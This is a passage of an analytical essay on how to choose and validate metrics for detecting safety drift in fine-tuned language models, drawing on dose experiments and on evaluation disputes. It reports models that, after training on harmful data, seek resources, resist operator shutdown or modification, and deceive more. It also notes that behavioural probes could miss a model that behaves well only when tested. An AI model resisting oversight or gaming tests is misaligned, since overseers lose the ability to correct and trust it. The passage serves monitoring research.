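where $M(t)$ is the metric's reading at time $t$, $d(t)$ is the amount of change the model has undergone by then, $f$ is the response that the test measures, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. If $f$ rises steadily, the metric goes up when the change grows and comes down when the provider reverses it. This makes monotonicity in dose a fairer requirement than monotonicity in time. But the test provides no information about $d(t)$, so it cannot predict whether a deployed model will show a steady trend.

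Real deployments also undergo several kinds of change together. With doses $d_1, d_2, \dots$, the metric's rate of change is

$$\frac{dM}{dt}=\sum_k\frac{\partial f}{\partial d_k}\,\frac{dd_k}{dt}.$$

Suppose the share of harmful answers rises by 2 points for each unit of careless fine-tuning and falls by 3 points for each unit of strictness in the system prompt. If both increase by one unit, the share falls by 1 point, even though the fine-tuning has made the underlying model more dangerous. The metric is monotone in each factor, but it can still move in the wrong direction for tracking the weights when both factors change.

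Nghiem and colleagues found that a response measured on one kind of change did not carry over to another. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, the activations had moved about as far as they would go by the first checkpoint, at step ten, so the size of the drift no longer showed how far a model had gone towards misalignment. The forest fitted on LoRA runs still ranked checkpoints well (an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93) but missed about 22% of the dangerous ones at its old threshold.

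Longer training caused false alarms instead. In runs of 626 steps on a harmless set of instructions, an alarm based only on drift along the main direction flagged about 69% of the checkpoints, though none of the models became misaligned.

How Raju's distances compare also depends on the kind of change. Under injected noise, Shesha's average reading across 16 language models was 1.5 to 1.7 times CKA's at every level. He also compared 23 pairs of models, nearly all of them a base model and its developer's instruction-tuned version. In these pairs, the ratio was 1.1 for the BLOOM family and 5.2 for Llama. The noise averages may hide similar differences between models, but a team that relied on the noise-test ratio would have badly misjudged how the two metrics compare on Llama.

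The amount of input change that makes a model fail also depends on the kind of change, so no single threshold applies, even for one model. Golsefid recorded the lowest level of each change at which a model's accuracy fell below 80% of its starting value. GPT-4o-mini reached that point when she added irrelevant or excess text to the problems, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not in either case. All four models in the study reached it when the added text contained conflicting instructions.

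The size of the doses matters as well as their kind. In Raju's averages, accuracy had still not fallen at a noise level of 0.05, so the high correlations come entirely from larger doses. A team worried about losing one or two points of accuracy should put most of its doses in the range where such losses occur, and compute its criteria only on that range.

Checking the result against real drift is difficult for outsiders. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests a newer detection method on TinyChange and then on commercial services, where the true changes are unknown. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. A provider can do this check more easily because it knows when it updated its models and what it changed. If it has kept the old versions, it can run every candidate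 metric on them in order, using its own past updates as the known changes.

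## How do the criteria rank metrics of safety drift in a language model?

Outsiders cannot rerun a provider's old versions, but they can use published experiments on open models instead. Kaplan measured several candidate metrics on the same series of deliberately damaged models, so outsiders can check whether the criteria give higher ranks to the metrics that registered the damage. Step-counting monotonicity does badly on this check. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, one metric had moved by 10 points and another had barely moved, but step-counting monotonicity ranks the second one higher.

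### Kaplan's experiment

Kaplan used two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. He fine-tuned copies of each on 6,000 medical questions. He trained some copies only on correct answers. For the others, a fixed share of the answers, called the dose, came from a set of subtly harmful answers to the same questions published by Turner and colleagues. He trained Qwen at ten doses from 1% to 100% and Llama at 75%, 90% and 100%. The amount of training was the same at every dose, so the copies of each model differ only in how much of the advice was harmful.

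The copies that saw only correct answers are the harmless control. Kaplan measured drift against them and not against the unmodified models.

Every copy answered three probe sets, each twice for the null test. The self-interest and oversight sets each have 30 questions in six paraphrases. The self-interest set tests whether the model declines resources and powers its task does not require. The oversight set tests whether the model agrees to let its operator stop or modify it, and a conditional yes does not count as aligned. The third set has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and refusing them counts as aligned.

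A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, scored the replies by sorting them into categories. It agreed with the reviewers' labels on 96% of the replies that took a clear position, but the reviewers were an AI assistant, which labelled 60 replies, and Kaplan, who labelled 20 of them. When the model scored 600 replies a second time, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. The scorer accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison, and the tested models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better scorer.

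The minimum detectable drift depends on how often the model gives the aligned answer at the start. With reasoning on, Qwen gives the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time, so its answers vary little and a drift of about 3 points is detectable. With reasoning off, it starts at about 85%, and the minimum detectable drift is 6.5 to 8 points. On the harmful-request set the minimum is 11 to 23 points, which is too large to track the change from one dose to the next.

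### Scores for monotonicity

The monotonicity scores in the last column below come from applying the step-counting formula to Kaplan's published figures for Qwen. Kaplan did not calculate monotonicity himself. The first three rows show the fall in aligned answers, in percentage points. The last two show how far the model's internal activations moved towards power-seeking or away from harmlessness, in thousandths of the typical length of the unmodified model's activation vector. Kaplan measured these movements with the trait directions of Nghiem and colleagues.

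| Metric | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, reasoning on | 0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 0.8 |
| Self-interest, reasoning off | 0 | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 | 1.0 |
| Oversight acceptance, reasoning off | 0 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 10.1 | 19.7 | 17.2 | 0.6 |
| Internal power-seeking reading | 0 | 8.8 | 21.3 | 30.7 | 40.7 | 43.1 | 1.0 |
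| Internal harmlessness reading | 0 | 15.9 | 23.6 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 29.2 | 0.6 |

Self-interest with reasoning on has four steps in the same direction and one step of zero. The version of the formula that Sun and colleagues use includes a zero step in the denominator but doesn't count it in either direction, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8. Oversight acceptance has four steps in one direction and one in the opposite direction, so its score is 0.6.

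A team choosing by monotonicity would therefore prefer self-interest with reasoning on to oversight acceptance with reasoning off. At a harmful share of 75%, self-interest had moved by 1.2 points, less than half the smallest change the test could reliably detect, while oversight acceptance had moved by 10.1. The criterion weights the tiny steps in self-interest between 25% and 75% the same as its 7.5-point fall between 75% and 90%. It also lowers the score of oversight acceptance for a 2.5-point reversal at the top of the range, where the damage was already obvious.

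The score of 0.8 is also fragile. One answer out of roughly 350 moves the self-interest rate by 0.3 points, so one different answer at the 25% dose would have changed the score to 0.6 or 1.0. Including the other doses Kaplan tested with reasoning on (1%, 5%, 7.5%, 95% and 99%) lowers it to 0.3. The scores for the internal readings are no steadier. Kaplan also took internal readings at the 7.5% dose, and including them gives power-seeking and harmlessness the same score, 0.67. Power-seeking loses its perfect score because of a single step of 0.6 units in the wrong direction, which is much smaller than the 6.8-unit difference between two copies trained on the same data with different random seeds.

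Rank correlation with dose also wrongly ranks self-interest with reasoning on (0.99) above oversight acceptance (0.94), because it ignores the size of the steps. Linear correlation accounts for step size and ranks oversight acceptance higher, at 0.92 against 0.81. But 0.81 is still fairly high for a metric that hardly responded to the first three-quarters of the dose range.

The other two criteria require several units, and Kaplan's data has very few. He trained two copies of each model at the 100% dose, with different seeds. If that dose is treated as failure, self-interest in Qwen with reasoning on has a prognosability of 0.98, because the two copies ended 12.1 and 12.4 points down. Llama's two copies ended 30.6 and 25.3 points down, which gives a prognosability of 0.87. Prognosability would therefore favour the metric that did not show the drift for most of its course.

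To calculate trendability, one can treat the two models as units and compare them at the four doses they share. The MathWorks formula gives self-interest a score of 0.99 when Qwen's reasoning is off and 0.87 when it is on. Four doses show little about a curve's shape, and other work suggests that shapes vary. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked a safety score while fine-tuning models on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. Qwen3-8B declined gradually and then collapsed on both. Llama 3.1 8B did the same on Dolly but declined more evenly on Alpaca. A safety metric may therefore have low trendability across models even when it measures each one accurately.

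### Ranking by detectable drift

A simple way to bring size back in is to divide each metric's drift by its minimum detectable drift:

$$R=\frac{|\text{drift at a given dose}|}{\text{minimum detectable drift}}.$$

A ratio below one means the team would probably have missed the change. At the 75% dose, self-interest with reasoning on has a ratio of 1.2/3.2, or 0.4. For the probes with reasoning off, Kaplan's comparison of the 25% copy with the control gives a minimum detectable drift of 8.0 points on self-interest and 8.7 on oversight, so the ratios are 3.8 and 1.2. Self-interest with reasoning on drops to last place, as oversight acceptance moves ahead of it.

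Engineers have added a similar criterion to their own lists. *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* scores wear indicators on "discriminability", which uses a control group of healthy robots to measure how well an indicator distinguishes real degradation from ordinary variation in operation.

The internal readings are harder to rank because their noise comes mainly from training. Using a different selection of test prompts changed them by only 1% to 3% of their full shift, while using a different training seed changed some traits by about 20%. Kaplan reports one pair of seeds for each trait. The models trained from the two seeds differed by 6.8 units on power-seeking and only 0.6 on harmlessness, but a single pair can agree that closely by luck. Using the typical difference across the five reported traits (10.0 units) as the standard error gives both readings a minimum detectable drift of 28 units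 and a ratio of about 1.1. Using each trait's own pair instead gives ratios of 1.6 for power-seeking and about 18 for harmlessness. Ranking harmlessness reliably would require more training runs.

The behavioural ratios are also approximate. Kaplan later measured the 75% copy twice more without reasoning, and self-interest was down 20.9 and 22.9 points instead of 30.4. Oversight acceptance was down 10.5 and 15.1. The noise also grows as answers become more mixed. The confidence interval for self-interest at 75% implies a minimum detectable drift of about 13 points, which would lower the ratio from 3.8 to 2.3. A similar increase for oversight acceptance would lower its ratio below one. The order of oversight acceptance and the two internal readings is therefore uncertain, but self-interest with reasoning on ranks last in every version of the calculation.

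### Ranking by specificity

A metric can change sharply for reasons unrelated to safety drift. Fine-tuning Qwen on correct advice alone moved its internal power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, yet this model was no less aligned than the original on the self-interest probes. A team comparing the two models would have seen a large move towards power-seeking without a corresponding change in behaviour.

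Monotonicity cannot reveal the effect of training itself, because every dose includes the same amount of training. The effect is therefore the same at each point and cancels out when the control is the baseline. Adding the unmodified model at the start of the series would not help, because the metric also rises between that model and the control, so the monotonicity score would stay at 1.0.

One measure of specificity is the share of the total movement that comes from the harmful content:

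$$\text{specificity}=\frac{|h|}{|h|+|c|},$$

where $c$ is the change from the unmodified model to the harmless control and $h$ is the further change from the control to the 100% dose. For the power-seeking reading, $c$ is about twice $h$, so the result is about a third. For self-interest with reasoning off, $c$ is 5.0 points (towards more aligned answers) and $h$ is 42.9, which gives 0.90. The figure for oversight acceptance comes from a second scorer that Kaplan used, a model that rates replies from 1 to 7.

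| Metric | Monotonicity | Drift at 75% ÷ minimum detectable | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, reasoning off | 1.0 | 3.8 | 0.90 |
| Oversight acceptance, reasoning off | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.93 |
| Internal power-seeking reading | 1.0 | 1.1 | about 0.33 |
| Internal harmlessness reading | 0.6 | 1.1 | unknown |
| Self-interest, reasoning on | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.92 |

The power-seeking metric ties for first with self-interest (reasoning off) when metrics are ranked by monotonicity, but it falls to the middle group when they are ranked by detectable drift and to the bottom when they are ranked by specificity. Specificity cannot be used alone, because it would put self-interest (reasoning on) back near the top. A team could first drop every metric whose drift it could not have detected, then rank the rest by specificity. The best two would then be self-interest and oversight acceptance, both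 with reasoning off. Their specificity scores are too close to separate them, but self-interest has the larger detectable drift.

Two metrics that are easy to compute also do poorly on the same test. The first is how often the reasoning model runs out of tokens before it answers, which can be measured without a scorer. The unmodified Qwen almost never ran out. The control ran out at least once on 30% of the probes and the 100% copy on 40%, which gives a specificity of about 0.25.

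The other is the refusal of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone lowered refusals by 19 points in Llama and by 31 in Qwen with reasoning off. Such falls seem to be common after fine-tuning. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for auditing fine-tuned models, found that 15 of 16 fine-tuned checkpoints scored lower on refusal than the models they came from. The size of the drop varied with the model and the subject of the training data. A falling refusal rate is worth knowing about, but it does not show that the training data was harmful.

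Nghiem and colleagues found the same weakness in single internal readings. Two of their Llama runs moved equally far along the main direction of drift, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the one trained on subtle misinformation. The runs did differ in their profile across all seven traits. The main direction explains 78.6% of the variation in their data, so the traits tend to move together. In Kaplan's data, the readings for honesty, corrigibility and confidence also score 1.0 on monotonicity over the six doses, but these scores add little independent support to the power-seeking score.

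### The average that hid the change

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader set of 47 questions covering seven kinds of behaviour, with reasoning on. Averaged across all seven, the 100% copy gave 2.6 points fewer aligned answers than the control, which is not a detectable change (the 95% interval ran from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4). But self-interest fell by about 18 points and oversight acceptance by about 16, although the second result was borderline.

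The dilution is easy to calculate. If $m$ out of $k$ behaviours each move by $\delta$, and each has independent noise $\sigma$, the average moves by $m\delta/k$ and has noise $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. Its signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\delta}{\sigma}.$$

The average has a higher signal-to-noise ratio than a single affected behaviour only when the number of behaviours that move together, $m$, is larger than the square root of the total number, $\sqrt{k}$. With seven behaviours, at least three have to move. If only two move equally, the average has about three-quarters of the signal-to-noise ratio of either one alone. In Kaplan's run, falls of 18 and 16 points with no change elsewhere would have lowered an equally weighted average by 4.9 points, which is less than the minimum detectable drift of about 7.6 points implied by the interval.

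A much larger study confirms that a single figure can miss changes in particular behaviours. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours on each of the 104 results. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to grow:

$$\Delta_b=\frac{r_b'-r_b}{1-r_b},$$

where $r_b$ and $r_b'$ are the rates of behaviour $b$ before and after fine-tuning. They compared these eight changes with the measure most studies report, which is the share of misaligned answers to eight open questions from the original work by Betley and colleagues.

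The single rate tracked the average size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but did not reliably show which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical single rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The single rate explained deception worst. Models trained on a dataset of wrong mathematics had an average single rate of zero, but their deception had risen by 0.31 of the possible increase, which a team monitoring only the eight questions would have missed.

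Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of these differences may come from the random seed. The researchers also did not ask the original models the eight questions, so they compared a level on those questions with a change on the other measure. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap in more than two-thirds of the pairs. Domingues and colleagues also trained matched controls on harmless answers, which showed almost no shift on average, so behavioural probes can be specific on a wide range of training data.

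### How reasoning hid the drift

The first two rows of the table of doses come from the same fine-tuned weights. With reasoning on, the 75% copy was indistinguishable from the control, but with reasoning off it gave 30 points fewer aligned answers. On held-out medical questions, the 75% copy gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% of the time with reasoning off.

Kaplan then limited how long the model could reason before answering.

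| Reasoning tokens allowed | 0 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in self-interest at 75% (points) | 20.9 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| Fall in self-interest at 100% (points) | 39.8 | 20.4 | 15.6 | 16.9 |
| Aligned answers in the control | 84.4% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 96.7% |

At the 75% dose, 256 tokens of reasoning, or a few sentences, hid about four-fifths of the drift, even though the limit cut the reasoning short in most cases. With the reasoning replaced by 256 tokens of repeated dots, or of one empty sentence repeated, the fall was about 15 points, compared with 23 for no reasoning in the same experiment. The effect of this filler is less certain, because the difference from no reasoning was clear in only one of four comparisons.

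Kaplan suggests three explanations, which could all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also restore the influence of the original safety training. The third explanation is a ceiling effect, in which reasoning makes every copy more aligned, including the control, and leaves less room for differences to show.

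The ceiling can explain only part of why the aligned rate fell so little with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the 75% dose cut the odds of an aligned answer from 7.2:1 to 1.3:1, a factor of about 5. The same factor applied to the control with reasoning on would lower its aligned rate from 96.6% to about 84%, a fall of 12 points, but Kaplan measured a fall of only 1.2 points. At every dose he checked, the model reasoned its way to a misaligned position and then gave an acceptable answer in under 2% of replies.

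The reasoning setting is therefore part of a metric's definition. A score with reasoning on measures the behaviour users see, provided the operator leaves reasoning on, while a score with reasoning off better reflects what training did to the weights. If a provider shortened the reasoning to save money, the score with reasoning on could fall sharply even though the weights had not changed.

### Limits of the evidence

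Both models are small, at 8 to 9 billion weights, and Kaplan trained only one copy at most doses. The finding that misaligned answers appear only at high doses with reasoning on rests on single runs at 90%, 95% and 99%, though these agree with one another. He also measured those copies on different server instances from the control, which can shift a reading by up to about 3 points. Drift may be less completely hidden in larger models. Kaplan cites Chua and colleagues, who trained a 32-billion-weight model on similar advice and found misaligned answers with reasoning on, but they tested only doses of 0% and 100%, and Kaplan's model also gave misaligned answers at 100%.

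The probes may make some metrics look better than they are. Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight for the main study because they had moved most in the preliminary run. He wrote new questions to avoid reusing ones that had shown large shifts by chance, and the fall in self-interest at 100% with reasoning on shrank from 18 points to 12. Two AI judges also rated the probes, on average, 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. Answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted as much as answers to the others, but all of these behavioural metrics could miss drift in a model that deliberately behaved well in tests.

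Kaplan also induced drift deliberately, and his dose is only one way to order harmful data. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) ordered four training sets for Qwen2.5 by how openly harmful their answers were. Misalignment was near its minimum for insecure code, 21.7% for bad medical advice, 13.9% for risky financial advice and 6.4% for extreme-sports advice, the most openly harmful of the four. With the sets in that order, the misalignment rate scores only 0.33 for monotonicity. Openness of harm may be a bad measure of dose, so the low score doesn't show that the misalignment rate is a bad metric.

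How a metric treats unusable replies can also change its score. Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, and his experiment with reasoning limits suggests that this hid some drift. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows a more extreme case, in which researchers pushed a model's activations towards misalignment by increasing amounts. One step beyond the useful range, only 4.7% of replies were still coherent. The misalignment rate counted only replies that were both coherent and misaligned, so it fell as if the model had recovered, even though 87.4% of the coherent replies were misaligned. A team should therefore track the share of usable replies alongside any metric that excludes unusable ones.

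### Similar criteria in pretraining research

No published study appears to have scored metrics of safety drift in language models by monotonicity, trendability and prognosability. The closest work is on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) tested 197 benchmarks in nine languages to find ones that would show early whether one training dataset was better than another, and kept 84.

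Their monotonicity criterion requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between a benchmark's scores and the training step, averaged over models. They also required the average score to be at least 20 times the standard deviation between models trained with different seeds, but exempted tasks in which the model writes free text because those are noisier. This ratio compares noise with the score itself rather than with changes in the score, so a benchmark that stayed at 40% with a standard deviation of one point would pass with a ratio of 40.

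A third requirement, meant to cover what those two miss, is that the best final score exceed random guessing by at least three standard deviations of the noise, which is close to the 2.8 standard errors in the minimum detectable drift. Penedo and colleagues therefore never relied on direction alone. They applied the monotonicity threshold flexibly, selecting a Chinese benchmark at 0.46 and a Swahili one at 0.44.

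A fourth possible criterion is whether a benchmark keeps ranking the same models in the same order as training continues. It was used only for information because no reliable threshold was found. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish benchmarks, also measures this consistency and treats tasks with values near or below zero as unreliable for early decisions. A safety team could adapt the criterion by checking whether a metric ranks several fine-tuned copies of a model in the same order from one month to the next.

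Monotonicity is easier to use as a criterion in pretraining than in deployment. Developers expect a model's abilities to grow throughout pretraining, so a benchmark whose scores don't rise is probably a poor one. In deployment, a metric may stay flat because the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

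## When does a steady trend come from something other than the behaviour of concern?

A metric can climb steadily while the model's behaviour stays the same. Monotonicity, trendability and prognosability depend only on the metric's readings, so a curve gets the same scores whatever caused it. Random walks can look like trends. Kaplan's internal power-seeking reading changed after training on harmless advice. A trend can also appear because users ask for different things, the scorer has changed, or the test is sensitive to a detail such as answer format. The metric may also be a poor proxy for the behaviour of concern.

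### Changed requests

Suppose a model refuses 2% of ordinary requests and 60% of risky ones, and 5% of all requests are risky. Its overall refusal rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60%, or 4.9%. If the risky share grows to 10%, the rate rises to 7.8%, even though the model treats each kind of request as before. If the share grows by one percentage point a month, the refusal rate rises by 0.58 points a month and gets a perfect monotonicity score by either method. If traffic from several customer groups changes in this way, the trendability score will be high too.

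Reweighting removes the effect. The team sorts requests into groups, measures the refusal rate in each group, and averages those rates using the mix of requests from a fixed reference month:

$$R^{*}_t=\sum_g s_{g,0}\,r_{g,t}.$$

Here $r_{g,t}$ is the refusal rate in group $g$ at time $t$, and $s_{g,0}$ is that group's share of requests in the reference month. In the example, $R^{*}$ stays at 4.9%. Reweighting can also reveal a change that the raw rate obscures. If the model had meanwhile become more permissive and refused only 40% of risky requests, the raw rate would still have risen from 4.9% to 5.8%, but the reweighted rate would have fallen to 3.9%.

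How well reweighting works depends on how well the groups are drawn. If the risky requests become more extreme, the refusal rate within that group rises, and reweighting doesn't remove the increase. The program that sorts the requests also has to stay the same. Rare groups also add noise. Of 2,000 requests a week, only 100 are risky at first, and the refusal rate among them has a standard error of 4.9 points. This adds little noise to the reweighted rate while the group's weight is 5%, but a group that was common in the reference month and has since become rare would add much more.

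A probe set avoids the sorting, because its questions never change. Comparing it with live traffic narrows down the cause of a trend.

| Live traffic | Probe set | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | Steady | Requests changed, or the model changed on requests the probe set does not cover |
| Steady | Moves | The model changed on questions users seldom ask, or a change in requests offset it |
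| Moves | Moves the same way | The model or the scorer changed |

To distinguish between the two explanations in the first row, the team can send the current model a sample of stored requests from the reference month, if its privacy rules allow that. If the refusal rate on those requests has not changed, a change in the requests users send is the more likely cause.

When a probe score moves, changed requests cannot be the cause, but the model may not have changed either. WhyLabs' *How to Distinguish User Behavior and Data Drift in LLMs* (2024), a blog post from a monitoring software vendor, gives the example of a clothing retailer whose model recommends a type of garment to each customer. If the shop starts selling to teenagers, the mix of recommendations shifts because the customers differ. Relabelling "bottoms" as "pants" also changes the output, even though the customers and the model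 are the same, and on a chart this can look identical to a swap to an old version of the model.

### A changed scorer

The equivalent of the relabelling, for a team that grades answers with a language model, is an update to that model. The team can separate the two causes if it has kept the old replies. Let $A$ be the replies it stored in January and $B$ the replies from June, and suppose the judge changed in between:

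$$J_{\text{new}}(B)-J_{\text{old}}(A)=\big[J_{\text{new}}(B)-J_{\text{new}}(A)\big]+\big[J_{\text{new}}(A)-J_{\text{old}}(A)\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in the model, measured by a single judge, and the second is the change in the judge. If the average sycophancy score rose from 2.0 to 2.6 and the new judge gives the January replies an average of 2.5, then 0.5 of the 0.6-point rise comes from the judge. The check needs only the stored replies and their original scores, so it still works after the provider has retired the old judge.

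Updates to a judge model can shift its scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, compared five pairs of successive versions and found that grading severity changed in all five. The size and direction of the change varied, even among one provider's models. Because the audit used models on a hosted platform, its results cannot show whether the weights or the serving software caused the shifts.

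Zhang and Yang (2026) removed that uncertainty in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by running fixed copies of an older and a newer model from each of three open model families. The judges scored research proposals whose defects human reviewers had already identified. The newer Qwen judge was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than the older one. The newer Gemma judge was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on a small set of test items, some of them chosen for being clean or flawed. On a wider pool it was only 0.11 stricter, a difference that could not be distinguished from zero. The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of the pool the same score, but it still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading the comments would not have noticed the fault.

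They recommend adjusting the scores if only the average has moved, re-scoring everything if the judge now ranks items differently, and dropping a judge that gives nearly everything the same score. They argue that about 200 calls to the two judges are enough to tell which case applies. They set the thresholds for this audit after seeing much of the data, although the thresholds then gave matching diagnoses on two later pairs of commercial judges.

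For monitoring, re-scoring the old replies so that one judge grades both old and new is safer than adjusting the old scores by a constant. The gap between the two Gemma judges' scores changed sign between proposals of different quality, so a constant that fits January's replies could be wrong for June's if the model got better or worse.

An update to the judge usually produces a single jump, which a team may spot if it plots the raw readings. Smoothing can make the jump look like gradual drift. With a 13-week moving average, a jump halfway through 26 weekly readings becomes 13 equal upward steps. Without noise in the readings, the smoothed curve gets a monotonicity score of 1.

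*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) checks the judge continuously by having the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of items that already have human scores. Because the items and human scores don't change, a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to diagnose because it also made the product look worse, but the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. If both the product and the judge seem to have changed at about the same time, the method always attributes the change to the judge, so a real decline in the product that coincides with a judge update could go unrecognised at first.

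Teams without human scores can use an unchanged model as a control, the part that ChatGPT-4o played in the SpiralBench comparison.

### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

Even with fixed questions and a fixed scorer, a test's results may change because of something other than the ability it is supposed to measure. This was the main issue in an early and widely reported dispute about drift in language models. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test asked whether a number was prime. GPT-4 answered correctly for 97.6% of 500 numbers in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, and news outlets ran headlines asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

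All 500 numbers were prime, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out. If a share $\pi$ of the numbers are prime, and the model recognises a share $h$ of the primes and $c$ of the composites, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\pi h+(1-\pi)c.$$

With $\pi=1$, the test contains only primes, so accuracy measures only how often the model answers "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always said "prime" and the June version nearly always said "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. They interpret this as all four versions guessing, with the default guess changing between versions. If a provider had shifted GPT-4's default from "prime" towards "composite" a little at each update, accuracy on the 500 primes would have fallen steadily and scored well on monotonicity, even though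 the model could never tell primes from composites.

Chen and colleagues added 500 composites to their test in a revised version that August, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell between March and June, from 84% to 51%. However, the March score depends heavily on which composites the test contains. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of these are divisible by 2 or 5, which is clear from the last digit. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on such a test, and a model that called everything composite would score 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor had prevented such shortcuts by excluding numbers with a factor below 30, which leaves only about 5% of the composites in that range. The two results are therefore compatible. The June version did worse on ordinary composites and primes taken together,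 but neither test shows that it had lost a real method for recognising primes.

Another part of the explanation is that GPT-4 had largely stopped reasoning step by step when asked to. The revised paper includes a second arithmetic test, on counting "happy" numbers (defined by repeatedly adding up squared digits). GPT-4's accuracy on this test fell from 83.6% to 35.2% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% when it didn't. A team monitoring only one form of the prompt would have reported either a large drop or a small improvement.

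Formatting caused a similar dispute over code. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems and submitted the raw replies to an automatic grader. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 52% to 10% between versions. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the grader was penalising the June version for adding text around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed that text, the pass rate instead rose between versions, from 52% to 70%. On an instruction-following test that asked for "yes" or "no" in square brackets, compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the word.

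Whether these drops are artefacts depends on what the team is monitoring for. The 42-point drop was real for a customer whose software runs the model's code directly, because most of its requests would have failed in June. For a team tracking programming ability, the same metric moved in the wrong direction. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the difference between capability (what a model can do) and behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Both sides accepted that behaviour had changed. Zou told Fortune (2023) that the paper's main message was that such drifts happen, and told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse overall.

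Several checks would have caught these problems. A probe set should contain every possible answer in known proportions, and the team should report accuracy for each answer separately. The team should also store the raw replies and score them twice, once strictly and once after removing differences in format. If only the strict score moves, the format of the replies has changed.

The team should also ask each question in more than one way. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from three benchmarks without changing the right answers, producing about 20 versions of each on average. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of grade-school maths problems as originally worded, but solved only 38.2% in every wording. They ran each version once, at temperature zero, so some failures may be run-to-run noise. Even so, an update could change which wordings a model handles well, and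 this could move a score based on one wording even if the model's ability stayed the same. Averaging over paraphrases, as Kaplan did with six per question, makes this less likely.

### Stable answers and falling accuracy

Some metrics accurately measure a quantity that has little to do with the behaviour of concern. Correct answers are often unavailable for live conversations, so a team may instead track signs of good reasoning, such as whether a model contradicts itself. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether such signs would reveal a loss of accuracy as a conversation grows longer.

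In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each had 30 conversations of 100 turns. Every turn contained new events, such as a delivery to a warehouse or a correction to a budget, and a question about the current state. An exact solver supplied the correct answers. In one condition the model received the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, while in the other it received only a correct summary of the current state and the new message.

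When given the whole conversation, all three models had an accuracy of about 0.6 over turns 1 to 5 but only about 0.1 after turn 20. Harder questions did not cause the drop, because accuracy also fell in conversations where the questions stayed easy. In those conversations, it averaged 0.10 to 0.14 over turns 21 to 100, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 for models given only the summary.

Three of Şenol's metrics can be computed without knowing the correct answer. Consistency is how often repeated answers to the same question agree. Coherence is one minus the average probability that neighbouring reasoning steps contradict each other, as estimated by another language model. Stability is how similar repeated replies are in wording. The figures below are for GPT-4o-mini when given the whole conversation.

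| Metric | Early in the conversation | Late in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Stability rose while the model was failing, so a team that took higher stability as a good sign would have thought the model was improving. Coherence fell slightly. Consistency fell more, but mostly after accuracy had collapsed, and between turns 6 and 15 consistency rose while accuracy halved. Şenol's explanation is that a model with the wrong figure for a warehouse's stock can reason coherently from it and give the same wrong answer every time.

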